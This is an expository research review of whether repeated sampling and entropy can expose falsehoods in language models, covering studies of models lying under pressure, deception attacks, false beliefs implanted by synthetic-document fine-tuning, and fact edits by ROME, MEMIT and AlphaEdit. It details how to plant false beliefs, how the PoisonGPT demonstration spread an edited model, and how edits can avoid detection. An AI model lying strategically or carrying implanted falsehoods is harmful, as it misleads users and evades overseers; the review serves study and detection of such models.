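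Yuan and colleagues sampled five rounds of reasoning per dilemma at temperature 1 and compared the first recommendation with the other four. Deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers conclude that deception is "metastable", meaning that small disturbances easily tip the model back to honesty.

The difference in these rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because any minority answer would seem fragile by this measure. In two independent samples of the same dilemma, deception followed by honesty is exactly as likely as honesty followed by deception. If 80% of all recommendations are honest, the deceptive ones must therefore change four times as often, because there are only a quarter as many of them.

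Yuan and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on how common honesty is. They took the internal states at the end of two rounds of reasoning that led to the same choice, and moved step by step from one state to the other. Gemma 3 12B's choice stayed the same along every path between two honest states, but along only 84% of the paths between two deceptive ones. Qwen 3 4B's choice stayed the same along every path of both kinds, unless the researchers added noise.

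When sampled repeatedly, the models often made different choices, which raises the *h*(ℓ) part of the entropy. But they were recommending what a person should do, so a model that recommended accepting undeserved praise hadn't itself lied to anyone.

Ren and colleagues come closer to a direct test by running the same prompts ten times on models under pressure to lie. They report the share of prompts on which a model lied in a single run and the share on which it lied at least once in ten runs. If the single run was typical, dividing the first share by the second gives a rough estimate of how often the model lied on prompts where it lied at least once.

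| Model | Lied in a single run | Lied at least once in ten | Estimated rate on prompts with any lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.5% | 67.4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 46.7% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 37% |

Lying depended heavily on the prompt. In ten runs per prompt, GPT-4o never lied on 37% of the prompts and lied in most runs on the rest. If it had had the same 44.5% chance of lying on every prompt, it would have never lied on only 0.3% of them. The two smallest models in the table were the least consistent. These rates are averages, so a rate of 71% could combine many prompts on which the model always lies with some on which it rarely does.

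The figures don't show whether the lies made the same claim. Suppose a model lies in seven of ten samples and gives the same true answer in the other three. If all seven lies make the same claim, the entropy is 0.61 nats, and if they make seven different claims, it is 1.97 nats.

*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) compared the content of lies, but within a single conversation. The researchers told models to deceive the user consistently and asked trivia, translation and arithmetic questions. After a false answer, they gave the model an unrelated task, then asked a follow-up question to test whether it would stay consistent with that answer.

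The models differed widely in how well they kept up a lie that was still in the conversation. When GPT-4o deceived a second time, its new answer was consistent with the first in up to 88% of cases. OpenAI's o1 gave deceptive answers to 91% of the follow-up questions, and 75% of those answers were consistent with its earlier lie. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B deceived at first in 80% to 99% of cases but did so again only 7% to 8% of the time, and only about half of those second answers were consistent with the first.

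### Indirect evidence about entropy

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, measured a different kind of entropy. They told small models to complete statements truthfully or falsely and used the models' inner layers to estimate the next-token probabilities just before the answer. The probabilities were more spread out when the model was about to lie. In their blog summary, they suggest this may be because there are more false completions than true ones.

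That explanation fits lies the model chooses freely, but it gives no reason to expect lies to vary as much when only one falsehood would serve a goal. The difference was also much weaker on a set of statements where the model was less sure of the truth.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether probes for instructed deception are detecting this kind of entropy. Across four Gemma 3 models, the correlation between the probes' scores and the entropy was never stronger than 0.454. Removing the part of the scores that entropy could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. So the probes weren't mainly detecting a wider spread of possible answers.

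No published experiment seems to have sampled a model repeatedly while it lied for a goal and reported the semantic entropy of its answers. The claim that strategic lies have low entropy is therefore mostly inferred from the mechanism. The repeated runs by Ren and colleagues support part of it, since they suggest that some models lie in most samples once a prompt gives them a reason to. Grouping those lies by meaning would test whether a model tells the same lie each time.

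### Consistency in human liars

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people, and their results go against the common belief that liars contradict themselves. In 1999, Granhag and Strömwall proposed the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis, which is that liars prepare a story and repeat it, while truthful people reconstruct the event from memory each time. Because memory is imperfect, an honest account can change from one interview to the next.

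Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson tested the idea in 2003 by twice interrogating each member of ten pairs who told the truth and ten pairs who gave made-up alibis. Members of lying pairs agreed with each other more than members of truthful pairs did. Individual liars were as consistent over time as individual truth tellers. Truth tellers made more "commissions", new details that appear only in the later account. The experiment was small, but later researchers have treated its main finding as well established.

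*Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent* (Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues) starts from the observation that liars can be as consistent as truth tellers. It examines repeated interviews in which liars had a cover story to hide a planned crime. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) also describes a "repeat strategy" among liars and presents an interview procedure designed to overcome it.

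The lying pairs are the closest parallel to repeated samples from a model. Two suspects questioned separately can give the same alibi because they agreed on it beforehand, and a cover story in the prompt makes a model's samples agree in the same way. If the prompt supplies only a goal and several lies would serve it, the samples can differ, as the stories of two liars who had never met would.

Repeated interviews with a single suspect are a poor comparison for fresh samples, because the suspect can remember the first interview and try to match it. A model generating a fresh sample can't see its earlier samples, so it can't repeat a story to stay consistent. Repeated interviews are more like the conversations in the experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues, where the model can read its earlier answer.

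The comparison also fails for true answers. People's honest accounts vary because people rebuild the memory of an event each time they recall it. A model's answers about a well-known fact all come from the same weights and may hardly vary. The human research gives good reason to doubt that consistency is a sign of honesty, but it doesn't justify expecting a model's lies to be more consistent than its true answers.

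## False beliefs implanted by fine-tuning

A model can also repeat a falsehood sincerely, because fine-tuning has implanted a false belief. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). If the training works, the model gives 450°F whenever a user asks for a cake recipe, and it isn't hiding a better answer.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. They used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They checked whether the model applied each claim, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true claims.

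### Building a world where the claim is true

SDF starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. The description also has to settle what else would follow from the claim, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of a year on Earth.

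A language model then lists types of document that could exist in this world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. Using a small commercial model, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for roughly $80.

The last step trains the target model to predict the text of these documents. Since they consistently assume 450°F, the model comes to assign most of the probability to that answer. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a short tag that the model read but did not learn to write. Without these measures, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

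The documents worked best when they agreed with the description and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Implanting a claim usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, with less plausible claims needing more.

Even an explicit warning often failed to stop the model from believing a false claim. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The model easily recognised such documents as false when asked, but the notice weakened its belief only in the most implausible claims. It worked much better to train a model on conversations whose prompt told it to act as if the claim were true. That model didn't hold the belief once the researchers removed the prompt. They suggest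 that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

### Why the documents need variety

Varied training documents push a model to store a false claim in a form that it can use in new contexts. A recipe, an oven manual and a kitchen safety leaflet share little wording, but all three can assume that cakes bake at 450°F, so learning that claim helps the model predict all of them. If every document repeated the same sentence, the model could predict the text by learning only that sentence.

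To test this, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the lowest variety, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect questions. A model trained on paraphrases could therefore answer "450°F" very consistently when asked directly and still reason from 350°F elsewhere.

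After fine-tuning on varied documents, all in English, the model gave the implanted answer just as often to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question didn't weaken the belief either, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned to react to certain words. Repeated sampling would probably miss a falsehood like this even if the questioner reworded the question each time.

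### Using the claim in other tasks

The 24 claims fall into four types, according to what the model already knew.

| Type of claim | Number | Example | Earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Contradicts basic facts |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist facts |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of recent events |
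| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's Assad government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | None |

The cake claim counts as egregious, so it is one of the harder ones to implant.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model would apply a claim unprompted by giving it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about indirect consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, and requested rough estimates, such as what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since ovens that run hotter may wear out sooner. Claude judged whether each answer fitted a world where the claim was true or the real world, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

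The model applied most of the claims in all of these settings, but was much less likely to use egregious ones in practical tasks. One subtle claim was that an invented researcher discovered in 2018 that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at certain mathematical ratios. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the model cited the researcher and wrote code based on her finding. The task included a hint, that traders' orders seem to cluster at certain levels. But the model also cited the discovery when asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, where the hint was much weaker.

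The results for events after the knowledge cutoff are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues mostly picked surprising real events and implanted versions in which these hadn't happened. The false versions were often already more plausible to the original model, so the training doesn't account for all of a high belief rate (the share of answers that fit the false world). When asked about these events directly, the original model declined to answer half the time and the trained model 20% of the time. The belief rates exclude these refusals.

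The researchers also tried to convince the original model with a prompt alone, using the most effective of 20 that Claude had written. The prompted model applied the claims widely too, whereas editing the model's weights directly mostly failed to achieve this. But when the researchers challenged the model, the prompt's effect was much weaker than SDF's.

### Challenging the belief

In one test, the prompt warned the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. The warning lowered the belief rate only slightly when SDF had implanted the claim, but substantially when the claim came from a prompt. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The model trained by SDF to believe that the amendment passed by 52% to 48% still said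 so after the warning, while the model that had only read the claim in a prompt gave the true result.

In another test, a second language model argued against the claim over several turns. The SDF models usually kept asserting it and often defended it with details from the invented world. But the arguments against them could be weak. In the published Kansas debate, the opponent argued that such a narrow win couldn't have had immediate legal effects, but didn't mention that 59% of voters had actually rejected the amendment.

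Detailed evidence had more effect. Belief in the implanted claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts. But a false search result moved the original model toward the false claim by about as much. The drop may therefore reflect how readily models accept what they read in a prompt more than how weak the implanted belief was.

Slocum and colleagues also compared the SDF model with the original model told to pretend that a claim was true. In situations where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave it much less often than the SDF model did on subtle claims and events before the cutoff. One would expect this if the pretending model still had access to the true answer and the SDF model treated the false one as true.

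Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in implanted claims either, whichever method the researchers used to produce it. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They varied the number of reasoning steps from 0 to 30, asked for deeper analysis, told the model to think for between five seconds and a working day, and in a separate test forced it to use an exact number of tokens. They stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself.

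On the cake question, Qwen's reasoning included both temperatures and described 350°F as common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. For every claim tested, it changed its position while reasoning at most 10% of the time. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives reasoning models little incentive to question firmly held beliefs, so a model trained to question them might behave differently. Across the several model families they tested, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models held the implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

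### Where the belief breaks down

Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under Newton's law, but would cut it to an eighth under an inverse-cube law. After SDF on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, and the claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when asked to criticise a text that stated the inverse-cube law, the model could identify the law as false.

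The model might use the false law in every solution to the physics problem and reject it in every critique. Each set of samples would then have an entropy near 0, and the conflict would appear only when someone compared the solutions with the critiques.

Most of the more plausible claims survived this kind of critique. Telling the model that a different model had written the text sometimes helped it find the falsehood. In another test, the model was given full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. It seldom chose the false world for egregious claims.

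The original model's probabilities were a good indicator of which implanted beliefs would hold. Slocum and colleagues offered it a true and a false answer to each question and measured how much probability it gave the false one. This probability predicted nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests (measured by r²). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was less useful.

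More varied training text can partly make up for low plausibility. One egregious false claim was that programmers customarily mark code with the comment "ignore below". Its belief rate was 80% when the researchers trained on 40,000 different documents, but 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents for the same number of training steps.

### Supplying the false belief in the prompt

SDF normally needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. In training, each document came after a tag containing the claim it assumed. At test time, the tag held a claim the model had never seen, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers then asked the model to plan a trip to Canada's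 capital or estimate the city's altitude.

An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's answers met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The same language model wrote both the training and test claims, so their similarity may have raised the rates after training. On false claims from two public datasets, the rates were lower but also rose with training.

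These beliefs were less firm than those from separate SDF runs. The model gave up more of them when a user twice told it that reliable sources contradicted them. It also did worse on events after its knowledge cutoff, because it knew nothing about them and tended to cite the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate, but they warn that the model may just have learned not to mention its source.

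The same weights can therefore produce different answers depending on one line of the prompt. At the learning rate the researchers chose, training raised belief in the false claims only when the tag contained those claims. Someone who sampled the model without the tag could get the true answer every time and learn nothing about its answers with the tag.

### Belief rates and entropy

Belief rates, like the lying rates reported by Ren and colleagues, are averages over many questions, so they don't measure the entropy of a model's answers to each question. Suppose a model gives the false answer 80% of the time across ten questions about cakes. If it gives the false answer every time on eight questions and never on the other two, the entropy is 0 on all ten. If it gives the false answer in 80% of the samples on every question, the entropy is 0.50 nats on each.

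A high belief rate limits how much the model can waver between the implanted answer and the true one. If there are only two possible answers, the average entropy over the questions can't exceed the entropy of the average rate, because entropy is a concave function of the rate. At a belief rate of 80%, the average entropy can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.50 nats, and at 86% it can be from 0 to 0.40.

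Other kinds of disagreement can still raise the entropy. Claude judged only which world an answer fitted, so "450°F" and "between 425°F and 450°F" might both count as belief, while semantic entropy would put them in separate groups. Longer answers often include invented supporting details, which can differ from sample to sample. The belief rate also leaves out refusals, so if a model declines to answer in 20% of samples and gives the implanted answer in the rest, its belief rate is 100%, but the entropy is 0.50 nats.

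The test in which a user pushes back is the closest to repeated sampling. Sutradhar and Roger ran eight conversations per claim at temperature 1, all with the same opening question, and reported the share in which the model still asserted the claim at the end. Grouping the eight opening answers by meaning would give a semantic entropy for each claim. The belief rates make low entropy likely for short, direct questions about plausible claims, but this is inferred rather than measured.

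### What probes find inside the model

A model that had only learned to say "450°F" might still represent the statement internally as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the real answer. A pair counted as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false.

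After SDF, the probe made this reversal for most claims, except the most egregious ones. A lie detector based on such a probe would probably miss most of these falsehoods, because the probe is designed to detect statements the model represents as false.

However, the reversal doesn't show that a belief is deep. The probe's classification also reversed for most claims supplied in an ordinary prompt, and the model readily dropped those claims when challenged. The probe was also less reliable on statements written as conversation, where it often classified false answers as true even in the original model, which had no implanted claims.

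Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The implanted true claims also came from synthetic documents, so the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising which topics the documents covered.

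This probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. For these, the researchers found no single direction in the model's activations that separated the false claims from true ones.

When the probe catches a planted claim, it may be picking up the style of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief. It relied partly on features connected with hypothetical situations and with whether something is normal or unusual, and the documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. Training the probe also required other claims planted in the same model and already labelled true or false, which someone investigating a single suspected falsehood wouldn't usually have.

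Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no labelled claims. It translates activations in a model's middle layers into the words that those activations make more likely later on. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up as the model processed each token of an answer. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words came up well above their normal level when the tag held a false claim. In a model trained by SDF, they came up for other false claims but not for the implanted one. The model that takes claims from the tag treated false claims there much like true ones.

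The comparison isn't exact. The original model wouldn't normally write an answer based on the false claim, so the researchers had it process answers written by the trained model, and its activations might differ when it processes another model's text.

### Comparing the model with its original

If the original model is available, comparing it with the fine-tuned model can reveal what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. The averaged differences still contained information about the subject of the fine-tuning.

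The researchers read this information in two ways. First, they translated the differences into likely words. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake claims, the top word was "Culinary". Second, they added the differences back to the activations while the model wrote, which exaggerated the effect of the training. When they asked the cake model for a joke with the differences added, it began writing about a method for baking cakes.

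The tests covered 33 models, 20 of them trained by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). GPT-5 received the activation results, could put five prompts to each pair of models, and had to work out what the training was about. It identified the general subject or aim in 91% of cases, compared with 39% without the activation results, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without them.

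Identifying the subject of the training documents does not reveal which claim about it is false. For a model trained by SDF, "cake baking" counted as a correct identification, even without any mention of 450°F. Training on true documents about baking would probably leave similar traces, so an investigator would still have to check the model's claims about baking against an outside source.

The traces also depend on how narrow the training data are. When Minder and colleagues mixed in ordinary web pages, even one page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the average score for each of the three small models tested was no higher than the score for merely identifying the subject. The models also lost some of the implanted belief, most of all Llama 3.2 1B. Slocum and colleagues also used equal numbers for the 70-billion-parameter model,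 so the beliefs they implanted may leave few such traces.

SDF can have side effects that don't depend on the subject of the implanted claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether names, including some the researchers had made up, belonged to real or fictional things. Models from separate SDF runs were worse at telling real from fictional than the original model was. Testing this ability might reveal that something has impaired it, but wouldn't identify the implanted claim.

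Slocum and colleagues found that a much simpler check, asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs, often led it to name the implanted one. They attribute this to the documents, which had described the claim as surprising, and advise against generating documents that do so. They also asked models what they had recently learned, describing the information as true in some questions and false in others. The models named the implanted claim about equally often either way, so naming it as false is not a sign that a model doubts it.

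## Facts changed by editing a model's weights

Synthetic document fine-tuning usually takes thousands of documents to implant one claim. Knowledge editing needs only a single sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome", and changes a few of the model's weights directly. Researchers developed it to correct outdated facts without retraining a model, but it can also insert false ones. The best-known methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, change the part of the model that seems to store the fact.

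### A layer as a lookup table

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which tended to stop the model from giving the right answer. With the noise still in place, they restored one activation at a time to its recorded value to see which ones brought back the right answer.

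Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. From this and similar tests, Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle layers work like a lookup table. A layer takes in a list of numbers that represents the subject (the key) and returns another list that represents information about the subject (the value). Later layers use the value to produce the answer.

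The table itself is a matrix *W*, and looking up a key *k* means multiplying the two. ROME finds a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome" and then changes the matrix so that the Eiffel Tower's key, *k*\*, returns that value. In simplified form, the new matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*k*\*)

Multiplying this by *k*\* gives *v*\*. Any other key gets a share of the same change, in proportion to its overlap with *k*\*. A key with no overlap keeps its old value, and a key with an overlap of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change. (The full method also uses a sample of Wikipedia text to limit the disturbance to other facts.)

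*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, a method that spreads each change over several middle layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the edited model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one at a time.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a safeguard by removing the part of each update that overlaps with the keys of a sample of facts to be preserved. In theory, those facts stay exactly as they were. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that the protection is limited. After 2,000 false edits to Llama 3 8B, the model's score on facts about similar subjects, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89% to 69%. Performance fell markedly after about 5,000 edits.

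### Why the objective removes uncertainty

To find *v*\*, ROME searches for the value *v* that minimises

L(*v*) = −(1/*N*) Σ ln P(new answer | *x*<sub>j</sub> + prompt, *v*)

The sum runs over *N* copies of the prompt, each with different random text *x*<sub>j</sub> in front, so that the edit works in different contexts. ROME also adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. MEMIT and AlphaEdit find their new values in much the same way.

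The main term is the ordinary training loss for text that always gives the false answer (*f* = 1 in the earlier formula), so it reduces to −ln *p*. This loss keeps falling until *p* reaches 1. For example, raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.98 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.02.

As *p* approaches 1, the entropy falls towards 0, as it does for any fully learned falsehood. At *p* = 0.98, the entropy is 0.098 nats if there is only one rival answer. Even if the remaining 2% were spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, the entropy of the next token would be only 0.31 nats.

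### How confident edited facts are

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured this on 1,000 edited facts. They inserted false claims one at a time from CounterFact, a set that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. The table compares the average probability of the new answers with the average probability that the unedited models gave to facts from their ordinary training. EMMET is a version of ROME that can also edit several facts at once.

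| Model | Facts learned naturally | Edited with EMMET | Edited with MEMIT | Edited with AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Every editing method made the new answers more probable than natural facts, but only some brought them close to 1. (The paper's text reports 98–99% for both EMMET and AlphaEdit, but AlphaEdit reaches that only on GPT-2 XL.) The difference in probability affects repeated sampling, because ten samples all give the edited answer 82% of the time when its probability is 0.98, but only 6% of the time when it is 0.75.

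The natural facts may also look less certain than they are, because the prompts are unfinished sentences that can continue in several ways. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Last Comic Standing was released on". The unedited GPT-2 XL continued with "DVD in the US on", and the edited model with "MTV". A continuation about DVDs lowers the probability of a channel name, but it doesn't show that the model is unsure which channel broadcast the programme. Semantic entropy on a direct question would probably show a smaller gap between edited and natural facts than these token probabilities do.

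The edit also has a weaker effect when the question is reworded. In tests by Meng and colleagues, ROME made the new answer 98 to 99 percentage points more probable than the old one on the prompt used for the edit, but only 63 to 74 points more probable on paraphrases. The new answer was still more probable than the old one on at least 96% of the paraphrases. So an investigator who rewords the question will usually still get the falsehood, but the sampled answers may vary more.

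Success rates for editing can hide this, because many tests count an edit as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit succeeded on 99% of edits to Llama 3 8B by that standard, which is compatible with the average probability of 0.75 in the table.

### High confidence as a clue

People have shown how editing could spread falsehoods. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it to a public model-sharing site. In 2024, Han and colleagues reported that edits could make language models repeat chosen medical falsehoods without harming their performance on other medical tasks.

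If edited answers are more certain than ordinary ones, unusually high confidence could be a sign of editing. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested a version of this idea on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by training a simple classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, using the model's last hidden state and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The table shows F1, which combines the share of edited facts the classifier caught with the share of facts it flagged as edited that really were.

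| Editing method | F1 |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |
| MEND | 54–81% |
| No edit (control) | 46–50% |

The probabilities alone were enough to detect ROME's edits with an F1 of 89–96%. Edits by MEND and MALMEN, which use a second network to compute the weight changes, were harder to detect. MEND also raised the probabilities of unedited facts, so high confidence was no longer specific to the edited ones.

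The test made detection easier than it would be in practice. It included only edits whose new answer had become the model's top choice, which favours answers the model is confident in, and it assumed the investigator knew the editing method. Edits would also be much rarer among a real model's facts. In the best case, ROME on GPT-J, the classifier caught 97.4% of the edits, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged had been edited. If the test had equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, if only one fact in 1,000 had been edited, about one flag in 15 would be correct.

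An edit can also work without high confidence. Gupta and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the new answer became the most likely one in every context. With AlphaEdit, this lowered the average probability to between 0.33 and 0.39, somewhat below that of natural facts in two of the three models and equal to it in the other. The edits also lasted better. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 88%, compared with 73% without early stopping. Such an edit would no longer stand out by its confidence, though sampled answers would probably vary more.

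Even a correct warning shows only that someone edited the fact, not that the fact is now false. Youssef and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer for the chancellor of Germany from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz, which corrected an outdated answer.

### Reading an edit from the weights

Later work looks for edits in the weights, so the investigator doesn't need to guess which facts to test. Youssef and colleagues made 600 practice edits and trained part of the model to output the new answer when given only the changed matrix. On new edits made with ROME or an improved version of it, the method recovered the inserted answer 89% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy was at least 85% for relations it hadn't trained on. The researchers attribute this accuracy mainly to editing making the new answer excessively probable. If an edit placed the Eiffel Tower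 in Rome, the method would output "Rome" without revealing that the edit was about the Eiffel Tower.

They also tried to undo edits by splitting the changed matrix into components and removing the strongest few, which they assumed carried the edit. At best, this restored the model's original next token in 94.5% of cases for GPT-2 XL, about 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 62.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. In Qwen, about a quarter of the edits survived. The successful reversals suggest that an edit often hides the old answer without erasing it.

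Removing components can also show that a model has been edited at all. The researchers had models continue 100 unrelated passages from Wikipedia while they removed 0 to 15 components. The edited GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for the original. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B, with 1.84 for the edited model and 1.36 for the original.

Heavy editing also leaves a trace in the size of the edited matrices. Gupta and colleagues found that thousands of edits with MEMIT increased the overall size (norm) of these matrices in Llama 3 8B more than tenfold, while AlphaEdit doubled it. Larger matrices give the edited layers more influence over the output, so those layers can override information from the rest of the model. All of these checks need access to the weights, which companies that offer a model only through an online service don't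 usually provide.

### Where edits break

If Steve Jobs had founded Microsoft, the university that Microsoft's founder attended would be a different one. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, a term that Cohen and colleagues used in the title of a 2024 paper on evaluating them. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, tested questions of this kind after single edits. They measured how often a model would give the edited answer to a question that it doesn't fit, such as "Steve Jobs" when asked for a university. These are the average probabilities for GPT-J:

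| Type of question | Example | Before editing | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | under 1% | 41% | 26% |
| Same subject | When was Microsoft founded? | under 1% | 54% | 33% |
| Different subject | Who is the founder of Amazon? | under 1% | 3% | 1% |

The lookup table explains this pattern. The edit gives the key for Microsoft a new value, optimized only to produce the answer "Steve Jobs". Any question that mentions Microsoft can retrieve that value, whatever the question asks. A question about Amazon uses a different key, so it is mostly unaffected.

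The same thing can happen when the new fact is true. *REACT* (2025) describes an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Dončić from the Mavericks to the Lakers. When asked who Dončić plays with, the edited model may answer "Lakers" instead of naming a teammate.

An edit does change some of what a model writes about related facts. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, ROME raised the probability of the multi-step answer implied by the edit from 5% to 18%. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, which are made-up details that fit the new field. Such details might differ between samples, so checking a longer text claim by claim could flag them but miss the edited fact behind them.

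Zhang and colleagues also tried adding training examples to MEMIT. Adding rewordings of the edited sentence helped the model recognise other rewordings but worsened its performance on the other tests, while adding other facts about the same subject helped. Slocum and colleagues found a similar result with paraphrased documents, and AlphaEdit also failed to implant beliefs deeply in their tests.

An edited fact can therefore be closer to a conditioned response than to an implanted belief. A model that believed Steve Jobs had founded Microsoft wouldn't give his name as a date. But the description of Pierre Curie shows that an edit can also affect what a model says about related matters, so which label fits depends on the effects of the particular edit.

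### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Suppose an edit makes a model answer "Rome" with a probability of 0.98 when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Ten sampled answers will usually all be "Rome", which gives a semantic entropy of 0.

When asked which landmark is closest to the tower, the model might name the Colosseum if it applies the edit, the Trocadéro if it relies on the original fact, or just "Rome" if the edit has overfitted. If the probabilities matched the averages that Zhang and colleagues measured for the ROME editing method on multi-step questions, "Rome" would get 41%, the Colosseum 18%, the Trocadéro 4%, and everything else 37%. Even if all the remaining answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be 1.16 nats, about twelve times the 0.098 nats of the direct question. Repeated sampling could flag this answer, although it missed the edit itself.

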